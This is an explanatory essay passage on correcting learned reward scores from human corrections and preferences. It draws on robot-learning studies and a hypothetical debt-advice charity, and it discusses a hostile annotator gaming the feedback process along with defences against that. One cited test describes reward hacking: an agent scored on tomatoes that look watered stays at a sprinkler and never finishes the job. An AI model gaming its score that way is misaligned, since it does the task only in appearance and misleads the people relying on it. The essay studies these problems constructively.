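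The charity could also read a low β for the clerk as a warning about its score, as Yamagata and colleagues suggested for low values of C. But a low β may simply mean that the person pushed the robot clumsily. A robot can also explain a correction fairly well with the wrong feature, and then it won't detect that anything is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it gets worse as the robot's list of features grows, because a longer list can explain almost any single push. The robot would then need many varied corrections to tell that no explanation fits them all.

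*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) added the next step by having the robot ask for help. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup over a laptop and someone pushes its arm aside. If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks her to teach it the missing feature. She starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then does the same in other directions. Each position in a movement should be less "over the laptop" than the one before, so a movement through ten positions provides 45 pairwise comparisons. The robot learns the feature from these, adds it to the reward with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

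In tests on a real robot arm and with users of a simulated one, this method needed much less human data than learning from full demonstrations, and the rewards it learned worked better in new situations. The researchers had to train on positions and orientations separately, because the robot otherwise picked up misleading patterns. They also assume that someone who corrects the robot knows what she wants to correct. This is reasonable when the correction concerns a laptop, but less so when someone feels that a chat assistant is slightly off.

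Later methods make the question more precise. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the robot's movement stays the same and the person changes the surroundings, so only the object that moved can explain the correction. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, names them in plain language, and asks for examples that cover them. Wide variation suggests the demonstrations didn't make clear how much the feature matters. Choosing questions this way recovered the person's goals better than asking at random.

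### Repairing a score with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a score that a designer wrote by hand and add a learned correction to it. They train a system on the current score, then ask people whether they prefer its behaviour or that of a reference system, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The correction is meant to leave the original score unchanged where the preferences agree with it, and where they conflict, it mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour that people rejected. The researchers then retrain the system on the corrected score and collect more preferences.

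In one test, an agent has to water tomatoes, and its score counts the tomatoes that look watered. When it stands at a sprinkler, they all look watered, so it never finishes the job. The other tests covered road traffic, pandemic rules set without regard to the political consequences of lockdowns, and insulin doses chosen with more weight on the cost of treatment than on the patient's health. In all four tests, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone. After two rounds of correction, it was well ahead in every test except traffic.

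This is the most direct evidence that objections can repair a score instead of reducing the objector's weight. However, the researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, so a steady pattern of conflict did reveal a fault. They also tested noisier preferences, but added noise is different from a source with its own goal. Optimizing heavily for the repaired score wasn't always safe, since much longer training in the insulin test eventually made the results worse.

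### Four designs for the charity

The charity could guarantee each of its five sources at least 10 per cent of the total weight, so that nobody could silence the clerk completely. However, the two clickers and the lender's employee would together keep at least 30 per cent, and the clerk would still lose most votes. The minimum helps most if the charity later corrects its score, because the clerk would regain influence sooner. In the earlier multiplicative-weights example, 30 extra failures left the clerk with about 4 per cent of the employee's weight. After the correction, the employee would have to fail about 30 more times than the clerk before their weights were equal. If the clerk's weight could never fall below a fifth of the employee's, it would take about 15. A minimum weight also encourages people to open fake accounts, because someone with ten accounts gets ten minimums, so the charity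 would have to give it only to verified people.

The charity could also use the score only to judge advice about means. For each pair of replies, it would ask every annotator which one more users will say helped them, and which one the assistant should send. Button presses can settle the first question, so the charity can use them to decide whose predictions to trust. They would not affect how much weight each annotator's answer to the second question gets. If the clerk correctly predicts that users will prefer the soothing reply but says that the assistant should send the blunt one, the charity learns that she understands users' tastes and still objects to following them.

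This roughly doubles the work, and the charity needs another way to weight the second set of answers. It would also have to sort written comments into those about means and those about ends. "This reply is confusing" could be about either, and managers who like the button would be tempted to classify awkward complaints as being about means.

A third design treats a fall in trust as a reason to inspect the score. If a source's advice used to raise the score and begins to lower it, while she still does well on questions with known answers, the score may have stopped measuring what it used to. The charity would read her recent disagreements before changing her weight. If it tested 200 annotators each month, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would do about two needless reviews a month, which is manageable. But the test would miss anyone who had objected from the start, as the clerk may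 have. The charity should also look for sources who do well on factual questions but keep disagreeing with the score about one kind of reply.

Finally, people whose weights were not based on the score could review it. The charity might choose former users by lot twice a year, show them some replies with high scores and some that annotators rejected, and let them change the measure. If managers instead chose only annotators with high weights, the old score would in effect determine who reviewed it. Such a review takes time and money, and it can still fail if managers choose the examples or if the reviewers like a soothing tone as much as everyone else does.

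The robot studies support parts of the third design because they show that unexplained corrections can reveal a missing feature. They don't test a minimum weight, weighting feedback by score only when it concerns means, or outside review. The case for those three rests on reasoning, so a charity that adopts them should treat them as experiments.

### An objection that leads to a new score

Suppose the clerk disagrees with the score on 30 of her last 200 comparisons. In 26 of those 30, the reply she rejects never tells the user to open the court's letter. The charity leaves the weight of her judgments unchanged and writes 20 pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include that instruction. She chooses the reply with the instruction in 19 of them. The charity now knows that she objects to leaving the instruction out, but not whether she is right.

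The charity adds the instruction to its list of features with a weight of zero, so nothing changes yet. It then sends each of 400 users who have a court letter one of the two versions at random, and phones them three months later.

| | Pressed the button | Met the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 80 of 200 (40%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| With the instruction | 68 of 200 (34%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

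Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 percentage points in deadlines met. The instruction also cost 6 points in button presses, so somebody has to decide how much a met deadline is worth. The new score could be

share who pressed the button + k × share who met the deadline

Replies with the instruction score higher than those without it if k is greater than 6/17, or about 0.35. A panel of former users decides that meeting a deadline matters at least as much as a press and sets k to 1. Replies with the instruction then score 0.99, and those without it 0.88. The charity recalculates everyone's weight from the old comparisons, and the choices that had counted against the clerk now count in her favor.

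If both groups had met the deadline equally often, the charity would have kept its score and trusted her less about what makes people open letters. The test would still have been fair to her, because its result didn't depend on the button.

### How a hostile source could use the same opening

The lender's employee can do everything the clerk did. He objects to replies that don't mention consolidation loans, says that the button ignores people's long-term finances, and answers questions about court deadlines correctly. When the charity shows him pairs of replies that differ only in whether they mention a loan, he always picks the one that does. The charity will learn exactly what he wants, but his consistency is no evidence that mentioning loans would help anyone.

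A method that corrects the score directly from preferences, such as the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, would tend to lower the reward for good replies that leave out loans if it used the objector's comparisons. The charity's procedure is safer because an objection can only start an investigation. But he may try to influence the investigation, for example by suggesting that the charity count how many creditors each user has after three months. If someone replaces five debts totalling £4,000 with one loan that costs £5,200 to repay, the number of creditors falls from five to one while the amount to repay rises by 30 per cent. People with nothing to gain should therefore choose the outcome measure, after asking who employs the objector.

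Another protection is a strategyproof method, which never rewards lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define a weaker version that allows a small, capped gain from lying. Either would discourage the employee from exaggerating. But he may sincerely want the assistant to recommend more loans, and a strategyproof method would count that preference like any other. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the sources of feedback represent the population the system should serve, so the charity can't use their analysis to decide whether he should be one of those sources.

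The employee could also exhaust the charity's budget by objecting repeatedly. If every objection leads to 400 phone calls, one a month would soon be enough. The charity could require several people to support an objection before it investigates, but that would be a hurdle for the clerk, who began alone, and the employee could meet it by recruiting colleagues. A better rule might give each verified person one full investigation a year and start with a few dozen calls. The clerk could use hers on the court's letter, and the employee could use his on loans.
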